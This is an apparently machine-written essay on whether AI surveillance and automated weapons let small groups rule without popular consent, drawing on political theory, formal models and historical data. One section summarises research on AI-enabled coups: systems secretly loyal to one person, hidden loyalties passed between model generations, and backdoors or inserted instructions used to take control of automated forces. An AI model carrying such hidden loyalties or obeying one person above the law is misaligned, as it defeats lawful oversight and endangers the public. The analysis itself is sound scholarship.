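# Machine surveillance, automated enforcement and the need for popular consent

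## The argument and its terms

Machine surveillance is the use of software to watch people, for instance by recognising faces in camera footage or transcribing telephone calls. Automated enforcement is the use of machines, chiefly drones and other robots, to do some of the work of police officers and soldiers. Governments have always needed a great many people to watch and coerce the rest, and those people could refuse. If machines take over part of this work, a government may need less cooperation, and a small group may be able to rule people who do not want it in power.

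In steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Ruling takes many people. Some watch the population, others use force against it, and the population itself supplies money, labour and soldiers.
2. All of them can refuse. A soldier can decline to shoot, an informer can keep quiet, and citizens can withhold their taxes or their work.
3. Because people can refuse, rulers bargain with them. They pay their guards well, share out offices, grant rights, or stop short of the orders that people might disobey.
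4. Machines do some of the watching and coercing, and so cut the number of people whom a ruler needs.
5. A ruler who needs fewer people has fewer to win over, so a smaller group can rule with less regard for everyone else.

Anthropic, an AI developer, makes a recent version of the argument in its 2026 guidance on how its Claude models should behave. The company says that people who took power illegitimately have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and citizens to comply, and that advanced AI could remove the need for all three groups.

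Steps 1 to 3 describe politics as it has been and are fairly uncontroversial in outline. The argument depends mostly on steps 4 and 5. Step 4 is a factual claim that can be tested by measurement. Step 5 does not follow from it automatically, because the leverage of each person a ruler needs matters as well as their number. Ten technicians who alone know how to run a surveillance system might drive a harder bargain than ten thousand informers whom the ruler could replace within a week.

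### Four terms

*Machine perception* means software that turns images, video or sound into identifications, transcripts or descriptions. *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression* (Feldstein, 2019) describes an early case in police work. In 2018 a Malaysian security force, the Auxiliary Force, announced a partnership with the Chinese company Yitu to give its officers face recognition, so that they could compare images from their body cameras with a central database. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) adds voice recognition and the newer practice of affect recognition, which aims to read emotions from tiny facial movements. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen see the spread of such systems as a major increase in what states can know about individuals and in the power states have over them. But knowledge is distinct from power,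 since someone still has to arrest a protester whom a camera has identified.

*Enforcers* are the soldiers, police, analysts and informers who carry out a ruler's surveillance and coercion. Many are unarmed, like the informers East Germany's secret police relied on heavily.

*Consent* here means the willingness of enforcers and citizens to cooperate or acquiesce, whether or not they approve. Some theorists define it more narrowly. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), which draws on the political theorist David Beetham, argues that rulers of complex societies need the voluntary cooperation of people who believe their rule is rightful, since no ruler can detect and punish every minor deviation. Beetham allows slavery as an extreme exception. His reason matters more here than his conclusion, because machine perception makes deviations easier to detect. A ruler with good enough sensors might be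 able to do without consent in Beetham's narrower sense, but a citizen who obeys out of fear still consents in the wider sense, and the question is how little a ruler has to offer or threaten to keep him obedient.

*Defection* means enforcers refusing to carry out orders or switching sides. Officials can also resist less openly. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) describes bureaucrats who slow-walk, leak and refuse to cooperate, and warns that autocrats with AI surveillance will root them out. An official who stalls has not fully defected, but he poses the same problem for a ruler as a mutinous soldier does, because the ruler depends on someone who may not want to carry out the order.

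### Three dependencies

A ruler depends on those who watch, on those who use force, and on the population at large for money, labour and soldiers. Writers on this subject often treat these as a single dependence on "the people", but it is better to separate them because new machines affect some much more than others.

Machine perception mainly affects how many people are needed to watch a population. A person can listen to one conversation at a time and follow perhaps a few screens, so watching a whole population used to take a very large workforce. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic reduction in the cost and labour of surveillance at scale. The size of that reduction depends on how many people must still check what the software flags, which can only be determined by measurement.

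Drones and autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, affect how many people a ruler needs in order to use force. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the human operator of a traditional weapon limits it in several ways: one person can control only one drone, makes decisions at human speed, and may refuse an unethical order. The possibility of refusal bears most directly on consent, but the number of machines per operator also matters. If one operator could direct fifty drones, a ruler would need one loyal person instead of fifty, even if that operator still approved every shot. Roff, writing for the blog Duck of Minerva in 2016, noted that a ruler owes such weapons neither pay nor favours.

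Machine surveillance and automated enforcement do not by themselves free a ruler from needing the population's money and work. That dependence weakens only if something else produces the wealth. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) considers an economy in which AI systems do a large part of the work and so generate a large part of the tax revenue. It cites rentier states, which live on oil or other outside income, as a partial precedent. These states tax their citizens less, the citizens take less part in politics, and the government can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. An oil state with no face-recognition cameras might therefore depend less on its citizens than an industrial state with millions of cameras.

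The three do overlap. Soldiers both hold the guns and come from the population, so replacing a conscript with a drone affects both dependencies. Close surveillance might also make it easier to extract taxes and labour from unwilling people, which would bring more of society nearer to Beetham's exception. And machine perception can affect enforcers without replacing any of them. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarises an argument he made with the security writer Bruce Schneier. Dictators have always needed police officers, analysts and censors whom they could not trust, and AI might help by keeping better track of these underlings or by replacing them. For instance, an AI system might flag a change in a local official's spending or meeting schedule without relying on an informant who has his own interests. The number of enforcers would then stay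 the same, but refusal would become more dangerous for each of them. A ruler could therefore reach something like step 5 without passing through step 4.

### La Boétie, Hume and Arendt

The idea that rulers depend on the ruled for their power goes back at least to the sixteenth century. Étienne de La Boétie, who became a judge at Bordeaux, wrote the *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* as a very young man. The date is uncertain, as his friend Montaigne gave 1548 and later 1546, while a modern editor puts it at about 1552 or 1553. The *Discourse* reached print in the 1570s, after his death, when French Protestants used it to stir up rebellion.

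La Boétie wanted to understand how a million people come to serve one man who has only two eyes and two hands. He asked where a tyrant gets enough eyes to spy on his subjects, or enough arms to beat them, if the subjects don't provide them. In the same passage he reproaches the subjects for giving up their revenues, labouring for the tyrant's pleasures and raising children to fight in his wars, so the passage already contains all three dependencies. His remedy was to withdraw support without violence: "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed."

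This is too quick as advice. A peasant who resolves on his own to serve no more is likely to end up in prison, and refusal frees people only when many refuse at about the same time. La Boétie gives a reason why they seldom do. In the third part of the *Discourse*, he traces the "secret of domination" to a chain of profit. Five or six favourites have the tyrant's ear, six hundred people profit under them, six thousand more hold provinces or handle money under the six hundred, and through them millions are tied to the tyrant. La Boétie thought rulers created offices largely to gain supporters, whatever work the office-holders did. This is awkward for step 5, because a ruler who replaces six thousand officials with software saves their pay but loses six thousand people whose fortunes depended on his own.

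David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), began from the same puzzle, the ease with which the few govern the many. He reasoned that since "Force is always on the side of the governed", governors have only opinion to support them. By opinion he meant the belief that a government is useful, has a right to rule, or upholds property rights. He applied this even to the harshest governments. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like "brute beasts", but he had to lead his mamluks or his praetorian guard "like men, by their opinion".

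Hume's remark about the guards implies that a despot can do without the goodwill of his subjects, at least for a time, but not that of the men who hold the weapons. Hume also argued that fear alone could not sustain a tyrant. Nobody would fear a man whose only authority came from fear, because the bodily force of a single man "can reach but a small way". Any further power he has rests on our own opinion or on what we presume others think, so people who fear him are afraid of everyone who would obey him.

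Hume assumed that a ruler's power beyond his own physical reach depended on other people's opinions. Automation puts that assumption in doubt, because a machine that identifies and attacks people on command would extend the ruler's physical reach directly. Hume's phrase about presumed opinion also suggests a less dramatic way that automation could help a tyrant. A tyrant with hardly any supporters can stay in power as long as each subject believes that the others support him, and surveillance that stops people from talking candidly would help to maintain that belief.

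Whether force will stay on the side of the governed is a separate question, and machines could shift the balance either way. Walter (2026), in *Ukraine Changed How I Think About Civil War*, asked whether cheap drones and AI would give citizens an advantage over an oppressive regime in the United States. Her first thought was yes, because most American technical experts work in universities, startups and private companies rather than the Pentagon. Her subtitle, "I wish I hadn't thought this through", suggests she later changed her mind. If cheap weapons spread widely, both sides gain, and step 5 holds only if the ruler gains more.

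In *Reflections on Violence*, Hannah Arendt (1969) named robot soldiers as the possible exception to Hume's rule. "No government exclusively based upon the means of violence has ever existed," she wrote; even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and a net of informers. She thought that better weapons had made hardly any difference to the chances of revolution, because states had always been far better armed than rebels and what counted was whether the troops obeyed. Only robot soldiers, in her view, could change this, by letting one man with a pushbutton destroy whomever he pleased. Her distinction is a good one, because a better rifle still needs a soldier willing to fire it, whereas a weapon that fires without him removes his chance to refuse. But the same essay repeats a forecast that robots would make human soldiers "completely obsolete" within a very few years, and armies still recruit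 them fifty-seven years later. Arendt also leaves out the people who build, repair and program the robots, any of whom might refuse.

### Two outcomes, and the evidence for each step

Anthropic writes of those who seek to "grab or entrench" power, and the two verbs describe different outcomes. Entrenching power makes an existing ruler harder to remove. He already has police, an army and a treasury, and can bring in machines gradually while his human enforcers go on working. A grab is when a small group takes power it did not have. The group starts without the state's obedience and must quickly gain control of enough force, which today means persuading or deceiving many soldiers. Machines would help such a group mainly if the state had already automated part of its forces and the group could gain command of them. Entrenchment may even make a grab harder, since a ruler whose machines keep him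 in power is also harder for plotters to overthrow.

The steps need different kinds of evidence. For steps 1 and 3, histories of armies, taxation and political rights can show whether rulers who needed more people also conceded more to them. For step 2, the best evidence is the record of soldiers and police ordered to fire on crowds, including those who obeyed. For step 4, the relevant evidence includes technical tests, staffing figures, and reports on systems in use, which show how much human labour remains once the equipment is running. Sceptics object most strongly to step 4. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) acknowledges that many people regard AI as a breakthrough that makes repression cheaper, faster and more precise, but argues that AI has inherent weaknesses.

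Step 5 is the hardest to test. Formal models can show whether it follows from the earlier steps and under what assumptions, but not whether those assumptions are true of any actual country. Statistical and survey studies, mostly of China, can show whether surveillance reduces protest or changes what citizens tolerate, but they concern governments already in power. There is no clear case of a seizure of power by means of machines, so anyone judging that outcome has to reason from models and the history of ordinary coups.

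## Formal and theoretical models of rulers, guards and citizens

Political scientists have built several formal models of why people who could refuse to serve a ruler keep serving him. The older models don't include machines, but machines are fairly easy to add, usually by lowering a cost or reducing the number of people the ruler needs. The modified models can then be used to test whether a smaller group can rule.

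### The winning coalition

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and several co-authors developed from the 1990s on, classifies people by their part in keeping a ruler in office. The *selectorate* is everyone with some say in choosing the ruler. The *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the winning coalition is about half of it, or less under some voting rules. Under a junta, the selectorate might be the officer corps and the winning coalition a dozen generals.

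A ruler can spend money on public goods such as clean water, which benefit everybody, or on private rewards for his coalition. If he has $100 million and 1,000 supporters, he can give each of them $100,000, which buys a good deal of loyalty. With a million supporters he could give each only $100, and he would do better to build hospitals that they can all use. The theory therefore predicts that rulers with small coalitions will provide worse public services, whatever their character.

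The size of the selectorate also affects how much a ruler must pay for loyalty. A supporter thinking of backing a challenger has to consider whether the challenger will keep him on afterwards. In the simplest version of the theory, his chance of a place in the new coalition is the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. If a ruler needs 1,000 supporters from a selectorate of a million, that chance is one in a thousand, and the supporter stays loyal for modest pay. With a selectorate of 2,000, the chance rises to one in two, and the ruler has to pay him more.

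Heather Roff applied selectorate theory to autonomous weapons in a post for Duck of Minerva. Since a ruler owes such weapons neither pay nor favours, linking them to systems that track people's movements and online activity would shrink the coalition. The theory predicts that the ruler would then spend less on everyone outside it. Xu's theory of surveillance and public goods also predicts less spending, but starts from what a ruler knows about his opponents. Roff added that the ruler might frighten the remaining members of the coalition into supporting him. But if he can do that, they are hardly members in the theory's sense, because he does not need their goodwill. The real coalition would be the people who maintain the weapons and keep them aimed at others.

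Roff considered the objection that rulers need bureaucracies and that bureaucrats want something in return. She agreed that this has held in most if not all cases so far, but replied that nobody has yet seen a system of oppression without human enforcers. Her reply is true but leaves the question open. A reader's comment under the post describes a more modest change, in which riot-control robots might still need remote operators. There would be fewer operators than riot police, and digital records would show what each of them did. They would also work unarmed in a few buildings, where a small armed guard could manage them.

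This would be a smaller coalition, but its members would be hard to replace. If only twenty people in the country can run the control system and the ruler needs ten of them, each has an even chance of a place under a challenger, so the theory implies that their loyalty will be expensive. Even so, making ten technicians very rich costs less than paying a police force. The danger to the ruler is that a challenger also needs to win over only ten people.

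### Guards who can turn on the ruler

The guardianship dilemma is that a force strong enough to protect a ruler from the people is also strong enough to overthrow him. Almost half of all leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 involved the military, according to figures that Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) cite in a review of formal models of autocracy. The danger varies widely between countries. *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships* (Svolik, 2012) reports that soldiers took part in removing or installing about two-thirds of Latin American leaders in those years, while the communist governments of Eastern Europe kept firm control of their armies for most of their existence.

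Svolik (2013), in *Contracting on Violence*, argues that military intervention in politics stems from rulers' reliance on the army for repression. Only the army can defeat opposition that is large, organised and potentially violent, and it uses that position to make demands of its own. In Svolik's model, intervention is most likely when the threat from the population is intermediate. Roughly, a ruler who faces little unrest can keep his army weak, and one who faces a great deal gives the army what it wants, so it has no need to intervene. When the threat is intermediate, the ruler and the army each have reason to test the other.

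*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) argues that a strong external threat can make an army more loyal, because soldiers who overthrow a government inherit its enemies, so plotters would have to win the coup and then the war.

Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds that an army can be disloyal without staging a coup, by standing aside while a crowd or a rebel force takes over. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so their officers have little to lose by standing aside. Paine argues that this is the main reason rulers fear competent armies. Such an army will fight for the ruler only if the opposition is radical enough to threaten the whole elite, including the officers.

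A drone has no career to protect under the next government and no wish to rule, so it will not stand aside or seize power on its own. The people who control its software can do both. Anyone who holds the command codes can order a coup, and anyone who can switch off the fleet can let a rebellion succeed. Paine's reasoning also applies to a company that supplies the system. If the company expects to sell to the next government, it has as little reason to save this one as a competent army has. A technician whose name appears in the logs of a shooting has much more to fear from a change of regime and would probably stay loyal. The ruler therefore still faces the dilemma, but gains if the new guardians are easier to watch or more deeply implicated in the regime's violence than the generals were.

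Rulers have long divided their armed forces into rival services to guard against coups, but this makes the response to mass unrest clumsier. Software could reduce this drawback, for instance by requiring codes from two services before any unit moves. Either service could then also block a crackdown by withholding its code.

Secret police pose a different problem because they can fail a ruler without turning against him. In *Preventive Repression*, Dragu and Przeworski (2018) model agents whose job is to stop opponents from organising. These agents can serve themselves through what the paper calls politics, using their influence to take a larger share of what the ruler gets from power, or through corruption, such as taking bribes from businesses. In the model, both the ruler and the agent are better off, and the ruler is more likely to survive, when politics is the agent's only option, even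 though corruption leaves the ruler's share intact. This is probably because an agent who lives off the ruler's power has to keep him in power, while an agent with another source of income can neglect his job.

Software can't be bribed, so replacing corrupt informers with cameras might strengthen a ruler even if the cameras detected no more than honest informers would. However, officials can still take bribes when they award the camera contracts. *Strength in Numbers?* (Dragu and Gieczewski 2024) presents a related model in which higher security spending can go with lower repressive capacity when corruption and similar problems grow inside the security services. A large surveillance budget is therefore poor evidence of effective surveillance.

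### Repression before anyone has organised

*Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) focuses on the ruler's opponents rather than his guards. It examines preventive repression, which takes place before any crowd has gathered. *From Democracies to Autocracies* links this kind of repression to AI through predictive policing based on surveillance data.

The government chooses a level of preventive repression, r, and stops the opposition from organising with probability S(r). The opposition chooses its organising effort, p. If the government fails to stop it, the opposition brings the government down with probability G(p). The chance that the government falls is therefore [1 − S(r)]G(p). Better technology, t, lowers both sides' marginal cost of effort, since the phones that help protesters to coordinate also help the police to find them.

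Staying in power is worth 1 to the government, and the government's fall is worth 1 to the opposition. With Cg and Co as their costs, the payoffs are:

Government: 1 − [1 − S(r)]G(p) − Cg(r, t)

Opposition: [1 − S(r)]G(p) − Co(p, t)

Each side increases its effort until a little more would gain exactly as much as it cost. That gives the two first-order conditions:

S′(r)G(p) = ∂Cg/∂r

G′(p)[1 − S(r)] = ∂Co/∂p

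In the model, the government gains more from repression when the opposition is likely to succeed, so it represses more when it expects a more determined opposition. The opposition gains less from organising when the government is likely to prevent it, so it tries less when it expects more repression.

Because of this asymmetry, better technology always increases both repression and the chance of stopping the opposition early in this model, while the opposition's effort may rise or fall. Repression increases because technology makes it easier and because the government expects organising to become easier too. For the opposition, organising does become easier, but it is also more likely to end in arrest before anything has happened.

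The government always gains if opposition effort falls, which happens when the reduction in the opposition's marginal cost is smaller than the reduction in the government's, weighted by how strongly the government responds to opposition effort. If opposition effort rises, the government gains only if it saves more on repression than it loses through the greater danger of being overthrown. Dragu and Lupu prove in an appendix that the results also hold when one side moves first and the other sees the move imperfectly.

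They work through a simple case in which S(r) = r, G(p) = p, and the costs are r²/2t and p²/2t. Solving the two conditions gives r = t²/(1 + t²) and p = t/(1 + t²), so the chance that the government falls is t/(1 + t²)².

| Technology (t) | Chance of stopping the opposition early | Chance the opposition succeeds if not stopped | Chance the government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
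| 0.58 | 25% | 43% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| 3 | 90% | 30% | 3% |

The government is in most danger at about t = 0.58, and beyond that point better technology makes it safer. Since t has no unit, nobody can place a real country on this scale, and only the shape of the curve is meaningful. Dragu and Lupu describe the peak as the point beyond which the opposition reduces its effort, but in their own formula effort keeps rising until t = 1, so between 0.58 and 1 people try harder to bring the government down but are less likely to succeed.

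Some technologies mainly help one side. Dragu and Lupu suggest that WhatsApp may help organisers and face recognition may help governments. If a technology makes action easier only for the opposition, the government still responds with more repression. In the worked case this eventually makes the government less likely to fall, but the extra repression is such a burden that the government would still rather have blocked the technology. If a technology makes action easier only for the government, the government's chance of falling is 1/(1 + t)², which declines as t rises. Machine perception belongs mostly in this last case, which is the model's bleakest, and a government that can choose between technologies will install cameras and ban messaging apps.

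Dragu and Lupu use Egypt as an example in *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?*, a shorter piece for general readers. The Mubarak government was poor at digital surveillance and fell in 2011. The Sisi government has practised it widely, and Egypt went about ten years without a protest movement comparable to the Arab Spring. Dragu and Lupu say only that preventive repression may be part of the reason. They are right to be cautious, because fear of the army could also explain the lack of protest. They also warn that a fall in killings and torture can be misleading, since a government that prevents protests doesn't need violence to suppress them.

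The model treats the government as a single actor. Dragu and Lupu mention that leaders must pay their agents and bear the losses when agents let them down, but they count this as part of the cost of repression, so no soldier in the model ever refuses an order. Better surveillance can still reduce a ruler's dependence on armed men without replacing any of them, because if it keeps a crowd from gathering, the ruler never has to find out whether soldiers would fire on it.

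### A crackdown with 100 squads

If a crowd does gather, the ruler needs enforcers who obey. An example with invented figures shows how much leverage each enforcer has.

Suppose a crackdown needs 100 squads and fails if more than 20 refuse. Each squad refuses with probability 0.25, independently of the others. On average 25 squads refuse, and the crackdown succeeds only about 15% of the time. Now suppose the ruler replaces 80 of the squads with machines that always obey. The crackdown then always succeeds, even if all 20 remaining human squads refuse together.

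But machines need people to run them. Suppose ten technicians keep the 80 machines working, any one of them can stop all the machines, and each refuses to cooperate with probability 0.25. The crackdown succeeds only if all ten cooperate, which has a probability of 0.75^10, or about 6%. The ruler is therefore worse off depending on these ten people than he was depending on 100 squads.

This result depends heavily on the design of the system. If the machines keep running as long as eight of the ten technicians cooperate, the chance of success rises to about 53%. With only two technicians, either of whom can run everything alone, it is about 94%. The ruler can also try to make refusal less likely, since ten people are far easier to select, pay and guard than 100 squads. If every technician has a veto, the machines give him a better chance than the original all-human force once each technician's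 probability of refusing falls below about 0.17. For a 90% chance of success, that probability must be about 0.01.

So far, the model has assumed that everyone decides independently, but real people rarely do, because they hear the same news and watch one another. At the opposite extreme, everyone makes the same decision, and all refuse together with probability 0.25. For a case in between, suppose the country is equally likely to be calm, in which case each squad or technician refuses with probability 0.1, or angry, in which case each refuses with probability 0.4. The average is still 0.25. The chances of success are then as follows.

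| Force | Independent decisions | Shared mood | Everyone decides alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 human squads | 15% | 50% | 75% |
| 80 machines that always obey, 20 human squads | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with ten technicians who each have a veto | 6% | 18% | 75% |
| The same, but eight of the ten technicians are enough | 53% | 55% | 75% |

Correlation helps the ruler of the 100 squads because he expects too many refusals on an average day and needs a day on which nearly everyone obeys. It would hurt him if his troops were more obedient. If each squad refused with probability 0.1, independent squads would almost never produce more than 20 refusals, but squads that all decided alike would all refuse one time in ten. A ruler with mostly loyal troops therefore has reason to keep units apart, so that one mutiny does not start another. When each technician has a veto, correlation can only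 help the ruler, because it concentrates the refusals on fewer occasions.

### Machines loyal to one person

The machines in the example always obey, but an order can come from a president, a general or a programmer. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, examines whom such machines might obey. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Advanced AI could replace soldiers, civil servants and workers with systems that have *singular loyalty*, meaning that they obey one person or a small group above the law. Someone planning a coup would then not have to persuade soldiers to join, or convince them that others would.

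The argument assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber-attack, and armed robots that can completely replace soldiers. A partly automated army might be enough, though, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could prevent other units from intervening.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default. They expect pressure to make the systems follow the law, but give several reasons why that pressure might fail. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and has a respectable reason to ask that military systems obey him. It is also hard to specify what a machine should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal. And governments at war, or threatened with it, may deploy systems before anyone has settled these questions.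 In one of their scenarios, nobody sets out to build an army for a coup, but developers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first. The robots then obey some illegal orders.

They also describe *secret loyalties*, in which a system appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else. An executive at an AI company could have the company's AI systems build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems. Each generation would pass it on to the next, until systems with that loyalty were used in the army. The executive would be seizing power from outside the chain of command, whereas a president who demands obedient robots is entrenching power he already has. The remedies they propose are mostly legal limits on what AI systems will obey and divided control over those systems.

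The central question is whether automated forces will obey one person over the law, and automation alone does not settle it. A robot that reliably refused illegal orders would restrain a ruler better than frightened conscripts do. In the crackdown example, it would be a squad with a refusal probability close to 1. But the ruler is among those best placed to decide how the robot behaves, and he has little reason to want one that refuses.

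Kulveit and co-authors raise a similar worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* without supposing that anyone plots a coup. In their account, human security forces tie a government to its people in two ways. First, a government cannot greatly antagonise its security forces, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from, because they might overthrow it or let others overthrow it, which are Paine's two forms of disloyalty. Second, security forces use discretion, both as organisations and as individuals, and can refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both ties. Kulveit and co-authors add that AI might allow a state to predict unrest and suppress it before it puts any pressure on the government, which would remove revolution as a last resort.

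Guards lose their discretion when a machine takes over the decision to shoot. Their tie to the population through recruitment depends more on who the remaining enforcers are. A ruler can weaken that tie without machines by recruiting guards from a favoured region or ethnic group. Automation would make this easier, because a favoured group too small to supply an army could still supply all the operators.

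States also have ordinary motives for automating. Kulveit and co-authors mention military competition, administrative efficiency and the appeal of officials who do not take bribes or build up their own power. Their account therefore relies less on malicious actors than accounts of coups do, but it also predicts less about timing, because each step might look like a sensible reform and no single step would mark the loss of consent.

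### Engineers, suppliers and badly informed rulers

The usual objection to these arguments is that machines create a new dependence on whoever builds and supplies them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on how AI companies use their own most advanced systems, warns that a government relying on such systems for critical operations could hand political power to the companies or individuals that control them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists ways someone could take command of an automated army, including backdoors, instructions inserted by insiders, and cyber-attacks.

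This weakness differs from the unreliability of human troops because a plotter who finds a flaw in software that every unit runs might gain control of them all at once. If he wins over a colonel instead, he gets one regiment and still has to worry about the others. In the crackdown example, the 80 machines behave like squads that always make the same decision, so a ruler who automates avoids frequent small refusals but accepts a small chance of losing the whole force. Using several suppliers would reduce that risk, but it would bring back some of the bargaining he hoped to escape.

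The strength of the objection depends on when the engineers can refuse. A soldier can refuse an order when it is given, but a programmer who finished his work last year cannot, unless he left himself a way to intervene. He may still be needed for updates and repairs, but if a surveillance system or a drone fleet can run for months without its makers, they have little leverage during a crackdown that lasts a week. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would reply that AI may eventually do the engineering as well. The ruler would then no longer need the technicians, but he would depend on software that he probably could not check himself.

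Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, goes further and argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states rule partly by threatening punishment, and nobody can imprison or frighten an AI agent. They also rely on loyalty to the nation or the party, which an AI agent can only simulate. The point about punishment has force for systems that act in unforeseen ways over long periods, because a ruler could not deter them. It is much weaker for a face-recognition system or a drone with a list of targets, because these need no motives. A ruler who gets reliable obedience may also not care whether the loyalty is real.

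Veitch also expects AI to leave authoritarian governments with growing numbers of redundant and disaffected citizens. These people would have more reason to rebel, but their strikes would have less effect because the economy would no longer need their work. In Dragu and Lupu's model, the outcome would depend on whether anger increased their effort to rebel more than surveillance reduced it.

Rulers also need to know what their subjects think, and repression makes that harder to find out. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. People who fear the ruler praise him, so he cannot tell how many would support a rival. In 1988 Augusto Pinochet, the military ruler of Chile, held a referendum on extending his rule, confident that he would win, and lost. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model in which a sufficiently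 repressive ruler must decide whether to mobilise his forces without knowing whether there is a threat.

Dragu and Lupu think modern surveillance might ease the dilemma, because a government can let people complain online, search what they write, and censor only the posts that might help them organise. This works as long as people keep writing what they think. Once they know that software reads everything and that complaints have consequences, they have the same reason to pretend as Pinochet's subjects did, and the ruler may end up with a detailed record of what people consider safe to say rather than what they think.

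## Historical studies of armies, taxes and political rights

In the formal models, a ruler gives people money or rights in exchange for the support he needs. Wars are a good way to test this assumption, because they changed how many soldiers and how much tax a government needed, sometimes within months, and historians can see what the population got in return.

### Andreski's ratio

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski gave the idea its best-known form in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). His *military participation ratio* is the share of a population that serves in its armed forces. He predicted that the higher the ratio, the more equal the society would be. He argued that armies shape society "mainly by determining the distribution of naked power" (quoted in History News Network's *Stanislav Andreski*, 2005).

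Andreski surveyed the historical evidence and found that when weapons and training became more expensive, the military participation ratio tended to fall and warriors grew richer relative to everyone else. Rowthorn, Guzmán and Rodríguez-Sickert (2011), in *The economics of social stratification in premodern societies*, get the same pattern from a model without political bargaining. Warriors in the model are richer than peasants only because their children cost more to train and equip, so warrior families need a higher income to replace themselves. When training costs rise, there are fewer warriors for each peasant and the income gap widens. A link between Andreski's ratio and equality is therefore weak evidence, at least for premodern societies, that rulers made concessions to people they needed.

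A ruler who needs soldiers may also give them welfare while keeping political power to himself. Stack (1980), in *The Political Economy of Income Inequality*, cites Andreski's example of Nazi Germany, which needed a mass army and took away its citizens' political rights, but kept their loyalty partly with cheap housing and an end to the threat of unemployment. In Stack's own cross-national analysis, South Korea in the 1960s was poor and scored low on democracy, yet its Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1, was 0.172 lower than his model predicted. He suggested that the war with North Korea had levelled incomes.

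Besides participation, Andreski considered how easily armed men could put down unarmed ones. In 1954 he was already worried that better transport and communications, together with the growing superiority of organised forces, would make it "fairly easy" to keep down the population of the world.

### Railways and the mass army

The number of soldiers a government can use depends on its ability to move and feed them. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) collected army sizes for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They analysed the 443 cases in which they had figures for a great power at war in a given year.

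| Century | Average wartime army | Average share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

For three centuries armies grew while the share of people serving in them hardly changed. Onorato and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of feeding large armies. An army that lived off the land soon exhausted it, and an army of millions would have starved. Railways removed that limit. After 1859, when France first made significant use of them in a war, wartime armies were on average about 2 million men larger and took in a further 2.1% of the population. The great powers as a group saw no comparable increase after the French Revolution, which many political scientists credit with creating the "nation in arms".

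A more direct test compares army size with the length of each country's railways. Each additional thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers, or 32,000 to 35,000 after controlling for population, income, literacy and democracy. Governments that expected a war might have built railways to prepare for it. Onorato and colleagues reply that such governments tended to nationalise their railways, and that countries built less new track after nationalising than countries that left their railways in private hands. The link between track and army size also appears in a wider sample of 60 countries since 1816.

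Onorato and colleagues expect armies to shrink because missiles, lasers and satellites let a state strike precisely from far away. The state then needs fewer troops at the front, and massed troops make a good target. Mobilisation fell by about 2 percentage points after 1970, roughly to its level before the railways. But the great powers have fought few wars since 1970, and the link between cruise missiles and smaller armies disappears when they leave both world wars out of the analysis. The evidence that railways enlarged armies is much stronger than the evidence that precision weapons shrank them.

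The railway result supports one premise of the argument about machines, that technology can change how many people a government needs, whatever its politics. However, the data set leaves out domestic police, and a state that fights its foreign wars with missiles could still need many officers to keep order at home. Long before drones, rulers with enough money could also hire foreign soldiers instead of relying on their own subjects. About half of the Dutch army was foreign during the long war with Spain, and in several battles late in the Thirty Years War foreigners made up more than four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command.

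### What the rich paid

Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage have done the most to measure how mass armies affected taxes on the wealthy. In *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), they argue that mobilisation for mass war led to demands that the wealthy pay more, and that political scientists had overstated democracy's role in creating progressive taxes. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, they tested both explanations on inheritance taxes from 1816 to 2000, comparing changes in countries that mobilised or extended the vote with changes in countries that did not. They found very strong evidence that mobilisation led to higher inheritance taxes, and little evidence that extending the vote did.

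Scheve and Stasavage's book *Taxing the Rich*, which Hemel reviews in *Taxation as Compensation*, reports that the average top rate of income tax rose from 4% in 1913 to 63% in 1920 in countries that mobilised for the First World War. In comparable countries that did not mobilise, it rose from 10% to 17%, so the increase was 52 percentage points larger in the countries that mobilised. The book also reports that in 1900 the top rate was lower, on average, in advanced economies where all men could vote than in those where they could not. Juliana Londoño Vélez reached a similar conclusion about mobilisation with income tax data from a large group of OECD countries, in work that the economics blog Marginal Revolution presented in *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015). She counted a war as a mass mobilisation if more than 2% of the population served, a threshold that the average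 great power at war did not reach in any century before the twentieth.

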